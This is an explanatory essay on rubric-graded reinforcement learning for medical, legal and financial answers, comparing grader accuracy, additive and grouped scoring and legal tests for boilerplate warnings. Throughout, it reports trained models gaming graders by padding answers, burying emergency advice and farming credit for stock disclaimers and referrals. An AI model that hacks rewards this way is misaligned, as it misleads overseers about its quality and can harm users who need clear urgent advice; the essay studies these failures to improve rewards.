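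The types of error overlap. If the criterion is "Advises urgent care and says why", crediting the advice alone could also count as a missing requirement. Either way, the mistake is especially damaging when grading caution, because "and says why" makes the criterion specific to the case. A grader that ignores those words rewards a stock referral.

Both graders made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, and the mix barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this reflects a basic limitation of rubric grading rather than a weakness of one model. However, the proportions cover all criteria and could differ for caution criteria.

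The grading prompt required an answer to meet every part of a criterion, so lenient instructions don't explain the errors. It made one exception, for criteria containing "such as", "for example" or "including", where the answer doesn't have to cover every example listed. A rubric writer who asks for "urgent care advice, including the reason" may therefore lead the grader to treat the reason as optional.

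### How much better graders help

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader removed most of the exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments and reduced the damage to the answers. When GPT-5.4 scored the medical answers without a rubric, training with GPT-4o-mini had lowered their overall quality by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.95 points for GPT-OSS-120B.

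The best graders are now about as accurate as people at marking single criteria, at least outside medicine. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labelled judgements about research reports and coding sessions. The top scores, which average accuracy on met and unmet criteria, were 94.7% for reports and 89.4% for coding. The human annotators scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. But the researchers had removed ambiguous criteria, and no model had trained against these graders, so the test was easier than grading during training.

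Graders can also be too strict. Peng and colleagues found that some grading errors came from accepting partial evidence and others from adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model graders agreed with human experts on 89–98% of the criteria the experts marked as unmet, and were stricter than the experts overall. A model can still exploit a grader that is strict on average by learning which phrases the grader wrongly accepts. Before training, the grader GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited fewer than 5% of criteria, but at least 15% of the new points it awarded in the medical run were false.

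Several cheaper remedies have limited effects:

- **Repeated marking.** Peng and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over three to five marks from the same grader removes random mistakes. It can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time, which is the kind a model can learn to exploit. Different models may do better together, since three leading graders shared only 16% to 21% of their errors.
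- **Stricter instructions.** On coding tasks, a strict prompt raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 8.5 points but lowered that of another model, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2. On research reports, it lowered both.
- **One criterion at a time.** Mahmoud and colleagues normally had the grader mark a whole rubric at once. Marking each medical criterion separately changed agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 points.
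- **Clearer wording.** *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made graders agree more with one another, but not with people.
- **Quotations.** Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, proposes that the grader quote a passage for each criterion. Nagl warns that a quotation doesn't prove that the passage meets the criterion. In the dog-bite case, the grader could simply quote the sentence about regions.
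- **Checks by a program.** *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses code instead of a grader for criteria with a fixed target, such as a particular time. This could confirm that an answer gives a tenant the right court deadline, but not that it explains the risk of missing it.

### Whether a cheap grader is good enough

Plesner and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that training doesn't need the best available grader. They trained small Qwen3 models on HealthBench and on PRBench's law and finance questions, using a range of graders, and had three frontier models score the results. Graders whose scores matched the frontier models' scores more closely did not reliably produce better models. On a mix of hard and ordinary HealthBench questions, GPT-OSS-20B matched their scores more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it scored 0.37, against 0.46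 for the one trained with Grok. Two choices that cut grading costs by about 99% came within one to three points of the best grader on average.

Some graders lowered the models' scores. Using LFM2 24B, a very weak grader, cut the smallest model's score on the same mix from 0.29 to 0.03 and shortened its answers to about one token. Qwen3-8B agreed moderately well with the frontier models, but using it as the grader cut the largest model's score from 0.33 to 0.11.

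These results conflict less with those of Mahmoud and colleagues than they seem to. Plesner and colleagues used inexpensive graders, including GPT-OSS-120B, but a cheap grader isn't necessarily weak. They did not train a model with GPT-4o-mini. They also stopped their HealthBench runs after about 100 steps, which may be too early for a weak grader to do much damage. At step 100, the models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with weak and strong graders were only about one point apart on HealthBench, but by step 450 the gap was almost four points.

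Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for reward hacking. In the PRBench runs, the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the 5,000-token limit, and the researchers couldn't tell useful detail from padding. The frontier models that scored the results used the same rubrics as the training graders and may share some of their weaknesses. These frontier models were unanimous on only 81.5% of 454 HealthBench criteria. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with graders that reason before marking also scored well with a stronger reference grader, partly because they learned to write answers that misled it.

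Even a perfect grader would still have to award points for generic advice wherever the rubric asks for nothing more.

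## How adding up points lets generic advice offset a missed decision

Points for generic advice do the most harm when they make up for a missing decision. In an invented example, a mother asks a chatbot what to do about her three-week-old daughter's fever. Doctors treat any fever at that age as an emergency because it can be the only sign of a serious infection. Answer A says only that a doctor needs to examine the baby in an emergency department today. Answer B suggests speaking to a health professional, lists some warning signs, recommends plenty of fluids and adds that an AI model can't give medical advice.

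| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises emergency assessment the same day | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Advises seeing a professional | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists warning signs | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Recommends fluids | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Includes a disclaimer | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **25** | **15** | **15** |

Both answers score 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6, although only A includes the advice to take the baby to hospital. The emergency criterion is worth 10 points, more than any other, but the criteria for warning signs, fluids and a disclaimer also add up to 10.

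Now suppose the first two criteria form one group worth 15 points and the last three form another worth 10, and an answer gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. A still scores 15 out of 25. B loses the five points for its referral because it omits the emergency advice in the same group, so it drops to 10. Points still add up across groups, so B scores 0.4 for advice that could lead to the baby's death.

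This small difference can determine what the model learns in training. If a model writes A once and B seven times, additive scoring gives all eight answers 0.6, so the model has nothing to learn from under GRPO. With grouped scoring, A gets an advantage of +2.65 and each B gets −0.38, so the model moves towards the emergency advice. But if the model never writes A, all eight answers score 0.4 and the model again has nothing to learn from.

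### What additive scoring did in training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the effects of training models on a medical rubric with additive scoring. The researchers used GRPO to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on RubricHub's medical questions, with three random seeds each. Doubao-mini graded the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from a different developer, scored the results.

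The researchers measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which were not used in training. These criteria include, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, checked every 50 steps, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of the 300 steps. A developer who looked only at the usual HealthBench score would have seen an improvement. Two graders that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers, much as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

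The smaller model's average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700, and important advice became hard to find. In one answer, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words, and a frightened reader might not get that far. If a criterion only checks whether the answer recommends emergency care, the answer earns the same points wherever the recommendation appears.

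HealthBench also includes a five-word question about a baby's fever. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the question. Under one of them, a referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the reader from seeking care.

### Testing the reward before training

The researchers also tested, without training a model, which edits to an answer raise its reward. They edited each of the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases in several ways and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. They compared additive scoring with their own method, ProRubric, and with a method that groups the original criteria without rewording them.

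| Edit | Additive | Grouped word for word | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under additive scoring, deleting the key advice barely lowered the reward, given that even a paraphrase moved it by about a point. Naming one extra item would more than offset the loss. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the reward far more, by 22.7 points. In a comparison of 35 medical answers, the position of a larger addition hardly mattered. It raised the reward by 41.4 points at the end of the answer and by 40.3 when the researchers worked it into the text.

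Additive scoring is only one possible reason why the deletion lowered scores so little. The untrained model met few criteria, so many of its answers may not have been earning the points for the key advice even before the deletion. The grader may also have kept crediting advice that was no longer there, as Fan and Yoon found in their own deletion test. Both explanations would also fit the small drops under the other two rewards. ProRubric is meant to protect the key decision, but it took off only 2.2 points when the most important sentence was deleted.

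### How ProRubric works

ProRubric reorganises a rubric once, before training. A language model sorts the 20 to 30 criteria of a typical medical rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. It then rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the group earns no points however good the rest of the answer is. In the newborn case, the first group might earn nothing if the answer suggests trying home treatment before going to hospital.

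The grader then gives each group a single yes or no:

**score = total weight of the groups met ÷ total weight of all groups**

A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. For a training case about injuries after a car crash, ProRubric turned 32 criteria into four groups worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. A response that missed one step in the largest group would therefore lose slightly more than half of the total points.

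Grouping also changes which improvements are worth most to the model. Under additive scoring, each criterion pays its own weight whatever else the answer contains. In a group, meeting one more criterion pays the weight of the whole group, but only if the answer also meets all the others. If the model meets each criterion independently, the expected value is:

**value of a criterion = group weight × probability of meeting the rest of the group**

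Suppose the model advises seeing a professional in 80% of its answers about the newborn and recommends emergency care in 20%. Under additive scoring, the emergency advice is worth 10 points and the referral 5. With grouping, the emergency advice is worth 15 × 0.8 = 12 points and the referral 15 × 0.2 = 3, making the emergency advice worth four times as much as the referral instead of twice as much.

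With ProRubric, the smaller model scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage, beating additive scoring on both. The advantage in appropriateness ranged from 7.7 to 15.5 points across seeds. The larger model scored 45.8 on appropriateness, versus 29.5 under additive scoring. On the question about the baby's fever, ProRubric's answer was half as long and met both consensus criteria.

ProRubric did little harm to performance elsewhere. Across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, the smaller model averaged 46.9 with ProRubric and 45.6 with additive scoring. It did slightly worse with ProRubric on ResearchQA, which rewards broad coverage of a research topic.

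Still, ProRubric recovered only 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the smaller model lost. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, probably because extra material could earn points by completing another group. Graders disagreed about whether its medical answers were better than the untrained model's when they compared them without a rubric. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers in about two-thirds of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

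### Which changes restored appropriateness

To find out why appropriateness fell, the researchers retrained the smaller model with one change at a time.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| **Additive, with one change** | | | |
| Response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
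| Critical criteria given more weight | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weaker KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Stronger KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Appropriateness criterion added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| **Criteria judged together** | | | |
| Grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
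| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| ProRubric with the appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain why appropriateness fell. However, the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

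The KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from its original behaviour. It restored most of the lost appropriateness only when it was so strong that coverage was less than two points above the untrained model's, so the model had learned little from the rubric.

The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the points for formatting and duplicates, and deducted points for needless tests. This reweighting didn't help, though many rubric writers would try it first. One reason may be that only 13.5% of the criteria counted as critical. With equal starting weights, those criteria would have held only about 38% of the positive points even after tripling.

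Judging the original criteria in groups, with their wording unchanged, recovered almost a third of the loss. A single rating of the whole answer, which Gunjal and colleagues also found best, recovered slightly more and matched ProRubric. In medicine, ProRubric's rewriting therefore added little to this simpler method. Partial credit worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In all the successful variants, the grader no longer gave each criterion its own points.

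Treating the whole rubric as one group gave every answer the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets GRPO used for comparison, which probably explains the lower coverage.

NAVER found a similar effect in its much larger medical model. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, additive scoring beat a holistic rating on HealthBench Hard by 56.19 to 50.50, but the answers grew to about twice the length. Adjusting for length lowered the scores to 3.82 for additive scoring and 31.94 for the holistic rating. NAVER suggests that an additive score rises with every criterion met, while a holistic rating stops rising once more detail no longer changes the grader's overall impression. It chose the holistic rating for its final model.

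These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the scoring rule. When the researchers grouped criteria without changing their wording, the grader gave each group a single mark, which may have led it to judge more strictly. Having the grader mark each criterion separately, then combining the marks with a program, would show how much of the gain comes from the scoring rule.

The effect also varies by field. On a separate set of general criteria, additive training lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a model can't satisfy just by naming something. In science, word-for-word grouping and holistic rating recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria seems to matter more there than in medicine.

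### Making the decision a condition for other points

Some rewards go further than ProRubric and withhold all points when an answer fails an essential requirement. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, sets the reward to zero if the model misses one safety-critical criterion. In its tests, models routinely met 10 of 11 criteria and scored zero. *Bank-World* (2026) applies a similar rule to mandatory requirements in banking tasks. *CARE* (2026), a training method unrelated to CARE-Bench, withholds all points only when an answer violates a constraint that targets reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* gives zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two.

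Under such a rule, Answer B would score zero in the newborn case. But a single grading mistake can also reduce a good answer's score to zero. And if none of the model's answers meets the essential criterion, they all score zero, so GRPO can't reinforce the better ones.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a softer rule in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. They had a model map which criteria depend on others, then reduced a criterion's points when the answer failed another criterion that it depended on. The criterion kept 60% of its points if the dependency was weak and 20% if it was strong. If every other criterion in the newborn rubric depended strongly on the emergency advice, B would keep 20% of its 15 points and score 3 out of 25.

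They trained Qwen2.5-7B with each rule and tested it on 500 HealthBench questions. The model scored 56.7 with additive scoring, 54.6 with a strict rule that removed all dependent points, and 62.9 with the softer rule. The order was the same on PLawBench, a legal benchmark. The researchers attribute the strict rule's poor result to uncertain grading, which can cause the rule to discard points that an answer deserved. These scores measure performance on the benchmarks' own rubrics, so they don't show whether the answers became more appropriate in the sense used above.

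Rewriting the criteria had part of the same effect. For example, "lists warning signs" could become "advises emergency care and lists warning signs". With such conditions added, the average score across three benchmarks rose from 66.4 to 69.9 under additive scoring, while the softer rule reached 72.6. A rubric writer can therefore reduce how much one criterion offsets another without changing the training program, although the grader may overlook some of the added conditions.

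### Whether the appropriateness measure favours caution

The untrained model scored higher on appropriateness than any model trained by reinforcement learning, even though it met few of the criteria written for each conversation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the higher score to conservative answers. A short reply that tells every user to see a doctor might satisfy many of the consensus criteria. If so, part of the drop after training could come from longer answers with less stock caution rather than from worse judgement.

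Several results suggest this explanation is incomplete. Some consensus criteria apply to non-emergencies, where sending the user to hospital counts as a mistake. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-4B to imitate high-scoring sample answers from RubricHub, without reinforcement learning. It scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and 35.1 on HealthBench, about level with ProRubric. A model can therefore do well on both measures. However, imitation training lowered the larger model's score on a difficult science test by 12 points.

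The separate set of general criteria, which gives no points for referrals, provides another check. It assesses whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful material and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. In medicine, the score on these criteria still fell from 50.0 to about 21 after additive training. But this measure also favours concise answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both measures, so the two results aren't fully independent.

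DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an imperfect substitute for a physician. On a 0-to-1 measure of agreement with physicians' marks, it scored 0.62 on the consensus criteria, while the average physician scored 0.65. The gap was widest for criteria about complex responses, where the model scored 0.45 and the average physician 0.57. This gap matters when training produces very long answers.

A more direct check would be to submit the same stock referral as the answer to every consensus question and score it. If it scored close to 54, the untrained model's result would be poor evidence of good judgement. This problem affects the comparison between additive scoring and ProRubric less, because both trained models write long answers and ProRubric scored higher on both measures.

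### Three diagnoses compared

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why models trained on rubrics gain points while their answers get worse. Each implies a different fix.

| Diagnosis | Repair that should work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing penalties | Add penalties or make them heavier | Mixed |
| Grader error | Use a more accurate grader | Less damage, but not none |
| Additive scoring | Judge the same criteria together | Partial recovery in medicine, little in science |

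In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested Mahmoud and colleagues' missing-penalties explanation on the same medical questions. After ordinary additive training, GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one in only 3.1% of comparisons. Giving more weight to absence criteria raised this to 8.5%. Adding two general criteria, one against unnecessary content and one against errors, raised it to 4.3%.

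In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one added criterion had a much larger effect, raising appropriateness under additive scoring by 8.2 points. It required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Its weight, between a sixth and a third of the total depending on the rubric, may explain the difference. It also covered nearly the same qualities as the consensus criteria, so some of the gain may come from training on something close to the test.

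Ryu and colleagues had more success when they built the penalty into the scoring rule. Their reward, called FORK, measures precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both accurate and necessary. It then combines precision (*P*) with the usual additive score (*R*):

**score = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)**

This formula, the harmonic mean, stays low if either part is low. With it, GPT-5.4 chose the trained model in 68.0% of comparisons, and answers shrank from 9,195 characters to 3,533. Replacing it with a simple average lowered *R* from 32.5 to 26.2, because high precision could make up for missing content. Penalties thus appear to work better when a model can't offset them with other points.

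FORK would do less against disclaimer farming, however, because the rubric defines which sentences are necessary, and a disclaimer it rewards counts as one of them. If every sentence in the two newborn answers is accurate and serves a criterion, both have a precision of 1 and an *R* of 0.6, so both score 0.75.

Grader error explains another part of the problem. A stronger grader reduced the damage for Mahmoud and colleagues but didn't prevent it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that the smaller model's appropriateness score fell by 28.1 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 8.2 under Doubao-lite, a model from the same family as the training grader. Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5% of the consensus criteria before training and on 44% to 46% afterwards. The model may have learned to write answers that this family of graders accepts, or DeepSeek-V4-Pro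 may be stricter about buried advice.

The evidence that additive scoring contributes to the loss comes from the experiments that kept the criteria and the grader the same. Grouping the criteria or using a holistic rating improved the results in medicine and dialogue, which neither of the other diagnoses predicts. But most of the loss in medicine remained, so additive scoring is at best one cause among several.

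All three problems can affect the same answer. Suppose B tells the mother to "see a doctor soon". The rubric has no penalty for the delay, and even a careful grader has to give B 15 points for the rest. A careless grader may accept "soon" as same-day emergency assessment and give B 25 out of 25, with or without groups. Heavier weights don't help either because, as Fan and Yoon point out, a loosely worded criterion is just as easy to satisfy at any weight.

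Grader error can also reduce a criterion's effective weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's influence on the average score is its weight multiplied by the difference between the grader's average mark for answers that meet the criterion and its average mark for answers that don't. Suppose the grader credits the emergency criterion in 90% of answers that recommend emergency care and in 40% of those that don't. The criterion's 10 points then have an influence of 10 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 5. A disclaimer is easy to recognise, so its three points keep nearly all their influence.

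Fixes for different causes can work better together. ProRubric and the added appropriateness criterion together raised the smaller model's appropriateness score to 43.1, higher than either did alone but still 11 points below the untrained model's.

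## Disclaimers and risk disclosure in legal and financial rubrics

Most of the experiments on caution criteria concern medicine. In law and finance, a standard warning can also have legal force, so US courts have had to decide which warnings do. They developed their test for boilerplate in lawsuits over company forecasts, and it also works for rubric criteria.

### When a warning protects a company

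Suppose a listed company tells investors that a factory will open next year. The factory opens two years late, the share price falls, and the investors sue because they think the forecast misled them. Since 1995, a federal safe harbour has protected some forecasts of this kind. Under the U.S. Code, a company isn't liable in a private lawsuit for a forward-looking statement if any one of these conditions holds:

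- The company identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make the results differ materially.
- The statement is immaterial, meaning too unimportant to affect a reasonable investor's decision.
- The investors can't prove that whoever made or approved the statement knew it was false or misleading.

Some statements fall outside the safe harbour altogether, including those made in an initial public offering.

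Under the first condition, companies get legal protection for including a warning, much as a model gets points under a caution criterion. Companies therefore have a reason to attach warnings to every forecast, and courts have to decide which warnings are "meaningful".

In *Oklahoma Firefighters Pension and Retirement System v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (Southwick, 2023), a federal appeals court rejected the theme park operator's warnings to investors. In 2018, Six Flags told investors that three parks in Nanjing, China, would begin opening in 2021. According to the investors' complaint, the company's Chinese partner could not pay for the construction drawings and had barely begun building. Six Flags opened each earnings call with a general caution about forward-looking statements, which the court called "classic boilerplate".

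The trial judge had also found those opening cautions too generic, but had accepted an executive's remarks during the calls that international deals sometimes take a long time and that income from them had been "lumpy" because of opening dates. The appeals court rejected these two remarks as well. The executive had made them in reply to other questions, and neither was a warning that the parks might open very late or never. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could go ahead, not whether Six Flags had committed fraud.

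The law firm Katten's *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability* (2026) describes a case in which a company's risk warnings were enough. Investors in MongoDB, which sells access to a database called Atlas, blamed a fall in its share price on a new pricing model that had slowed growth, and said the company had not warned them adequately. But MongoDB had told them that customers might use Atlas more slowly than it expected, and that some had already declined to renew because of their budgets or competing products. In April 2026, a New York judge dismissed the case because these warnings gave substantive, company-specific reasons why usage might fall short.

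### A working test for boilerplate

The two cases suggest testing whether a warning is tailored to the company and the specific risk. The caution at the start of Six Flags' calls was tailored to neither, because any listed company could have used it. The remark about lumpy income was specific to Six Flags' business but didn't address the risk that the parks would never open. MongoDB named both the product and the problem in its warnings.

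For a chatbot, the relevant details are those of the user's situation rather than a company's. "Because you are 68 and take ramipril, it is especially important to consult your doctor" fails in the same way as the remark about lumpy income, because it includes the user's age and medication but not the danger to his kidneys.

A warning can fail even when it covers the right subject. American Express published the same caution about its high-yield investments in January and May 2001, although its May report disclosed a $182 million loss. According to Dykema's *New Guidance for Protecting Forward-Looking Statements*, an appeals court held in 2010 that a caution must reflect new information. The lawyer Cydney Posner writes that the court also found the wording close to boilerplate, since it amounted to little more than a statement that a worse portfolio would mean losses. American Express still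 won because the investors had not adequately alleged that it knew its forecast was false.

A warning can also leave out how large a risk is, or that the problem has already begun. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, told investors that its profit margins would fall as it sold more sensors for driver-assistance systems. In February 2026, a court let a lawsuit proceed because Hesai had not disclosed how much lower the margins on those sensors already were. Katten also describes cases against the exercise company Peloton and the toy maker Funko. Both had warned that problems might occur, and investors plausibly alleged that those problems had already begun. A chatbot makes the same mistake if it tells a tenant that missing a court deadline "could have consequences" when she missed it last week.

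More detail doesn't always improve a risk disclosure. Katten cites a ruling that the law doesn't require maximum specificity, partly because a very precise warning can mislead investors or help an attacker.

The courts' standard is also lower than the one a good adviser would meet. MongoDB's warnings did not tell investors how likely the slowdown was or what to do about it. The safe harbour exists to limit companies' liability and doesn't govern a chatbot's advice. But the working test is still useful to rubric writers and reviewers, because they can quickly imagine the same warning in an answer to another user or about another risk.

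### Why companies keep generic warnings

Listed companies must also describe their main risks in their annual reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has tried for years to keep generic risks out of these descriptions. Its rule used to read, "Do not present risks that could apply generically to any registrant or any offering." PLI's *Disclosure Modernization Continues* notes that companies often presented them anyway.

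In August 2020, the SEC (2020) changed its risk disclosure rule, which had forbidden companies from listing generic risks and now discourages it. Companies that list them must put them at the end of the risk factors section under a separate heading. If the section exceeds 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

The change did not make the sections shorter overall. *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a review of 88 companies that had filed their reports by early February 2021, which found that the sections were getting longer. SEC chair Paul Atkins said in a 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, that some companies may have cut their sections to under 15 pages, but many more kept the long version and added a summary at the top. Atkins was a commissioner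 in 2005, when the SEC extended the risk factor requirement to annual reports, and recalled expecting two or three pages about "what keeps management up at night".

Companies have good reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors may sue over a missing warning, while an extra one has almost no downside. The 2020 rule moved generic warnings to the end of the risk section but left these incentives largely unchanged. A model faces similar incentives when a rubric gives points for each warning and doesn't penalize needless ones.

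Atkins suggested that the SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks common to most businesses, so that the annual report could leave them out and concentrate on the company's own. Alternatively, the SEC could protect companies from liability for omitting widely publicised events that affect nearly everyone, which would remove much of the reason for writing generic warnings. According to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), the agency's reform of its risk disclosure requirements was still to come in late November 2026.

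### Legal purposes of a generic disclaimer

Some generic disclaimers are useful even though they fail the working test. Under the safe harbour, for example, a stock caution that actual results might differ is enough for an executive's spoken forecast if the executive also tells listeners which available document lists the specific risks, and that document contains meaningful warnings.

Disclaimers also matter under the rules on unauthorised practice of law. US states generally reserve legal practice for licensed lawyers, but they define it differently. Texas, for example, excludes books, forms, software and similar products from its definition if they state clearly and conspicuously that they are not a substitute for an attorney's advice. For a product that qualifies, the stock disclaimer has legal effect, and tailoring it to the reader would add nothing. It is less clear whether this exclusion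 covers a chatbot that applies the law to a user's own facts. More generally, a disclaimer can help show that a user had no reason to believe they had hired a lawyer, but it doesn't settle whether the service was practising law.

The rules on investment advice draw a similar line between general and personal advice. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 regulates people in the business of advising others about securities for pay, but exempts genuine publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court applied that exemption to investment newsletters that gave all their subscribers the same impersonal advice. A notice that an answer is "general information" therefore refers to a distinction with legal consequences, but the notice can't make an answer general if the answer tells a particular person what to do with their savings.

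As a legal or financial answer deals more closely with the user's facts, it becomes more useful, but also more like the advice that only licensed professionals may give. A developer may therefore want a disclaimer in every answer to protect itself. But a rubric shouldn't award points for the disclaimer, because the same one would suit the best and worst answers equally well.

### How PRBench scores caution

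Akyürek and colleagues at Scale AI released PRBench in November 2025. It has 600 finance tasks and 500 law tasks, with 19,356 criteria in total. The 182 professionals who wrote the tasks based them on their own work or on clients' questions. The legal contributors had a law degree, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. The tasks cover 114 countries and territories, and about 30% involve more than one exchange with the chatbot.

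Each task has between 10 and 30 criteria. The expert first chose one of six levels of importance for a criterion and then a value within that level:

| Level | Value |
|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 |
| Important | +4 to +7 |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 |
| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 |

The overall score uses the same formula as HealthBench, so points for a disclaimer can offset a missing legal deadline here too.

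PRBench also requires each criterion to test exactly one thing. This should stop graders from giving full points when an answer meets only half of a criterion. But the rule can make boilerplate easier to reward. An expert who wants the answer to recommend a lawyer and explain why has to write two criteria, and a stock referral then earns all the points for the first. The expert can avoid this by making the criterion specific, for example "States that the court may decide without the tenant if she doesn't reply by 14 March".

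The experts also assigned each criterion to a category. The legal category for caution, Risk & Ethical Disclosure, covers answers that point out limitations, include disclaimers "where necessary", avoid misleading or unsafe advice and follow the rules on unauthorised practice. The financial category, Risk & Regulatory Disclosure, covers financial or compliance risks connected to the user's request or the answer's methods.

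Stock text can satisfy the legal definition more easily than the financial one. "This is not legal advice" counts as a disclaimer in any legal answer, so the model can include it without knowing anything about the case. The words "where necessary" are meant to prevent needless disclaimers, but they help only if the expert writing the rubric decides whether this user needs one. A criterion that follows the financial definition requires the model to know the risks of the specific request. "All investments carry risk" doesn't address the risks of a particular loan or tax structure.

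The experts worked from these definitions, but models earn points by meeting individual criteria. A legal expert may have written many specific criteria, and a financial expert some loose ones. Both fields also have a category called Handling Uncertainty, which covers stated assumptions, clarifying questions and alternative scenarios. A model could also try to meet the criteria in this category with stock phrases, such as "the answer depends on your circumstances".

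The right kind of caution also depends on who is asking. The user is an expert in 74% of the finance tasks and 53% of the legal ones. A corporate treasurer who asks how to keep enough cash through a market shock is already a financial professional, so telling her to consult one doesn't help. In the other 47% of the legal tasks, the user is not an expert, and a referral can be the most important part of the answer.

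### What the experts agreed on

A second group of experts checked the criteria and judged them accurate, relevant and well constructed 93.9% of the time. This is good evidence that the criteria describe parts of a good answer. But, as with HealthBench's consensus criteria, experts can approve a criterion that rewards boilerplate. For example, "Advises the user to consult a lawyer" could pass the check in hundreds of tasks.

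Agreement was lower when experts marked actual answers. On 101 tasks, two experts and several model graders marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two experts' marks had a kappa of 0.589, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o4-mini had a kappa of 0.603 with the experts, and Akyürek and colleagues chose it as the grader because of this agreement and its low price. These results combine all categories, so they don't show whether experts agree on what counts as an adequate disclaimer.

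### The leader on legal disclosure

Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models. The best scores were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law, or 0.39 and 0.37 on the harder half of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rankings are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that a model can be the most cautious without being the most accurate. xAI's Grok 4 Fast led by a large margin on legal disclosure, while GPT-5 led on legal accuracy. GPT-5 was also more than 10% ahead of Grok 4 Fast on procedural correctness, which covers matters such as deadlines and formal requirements.

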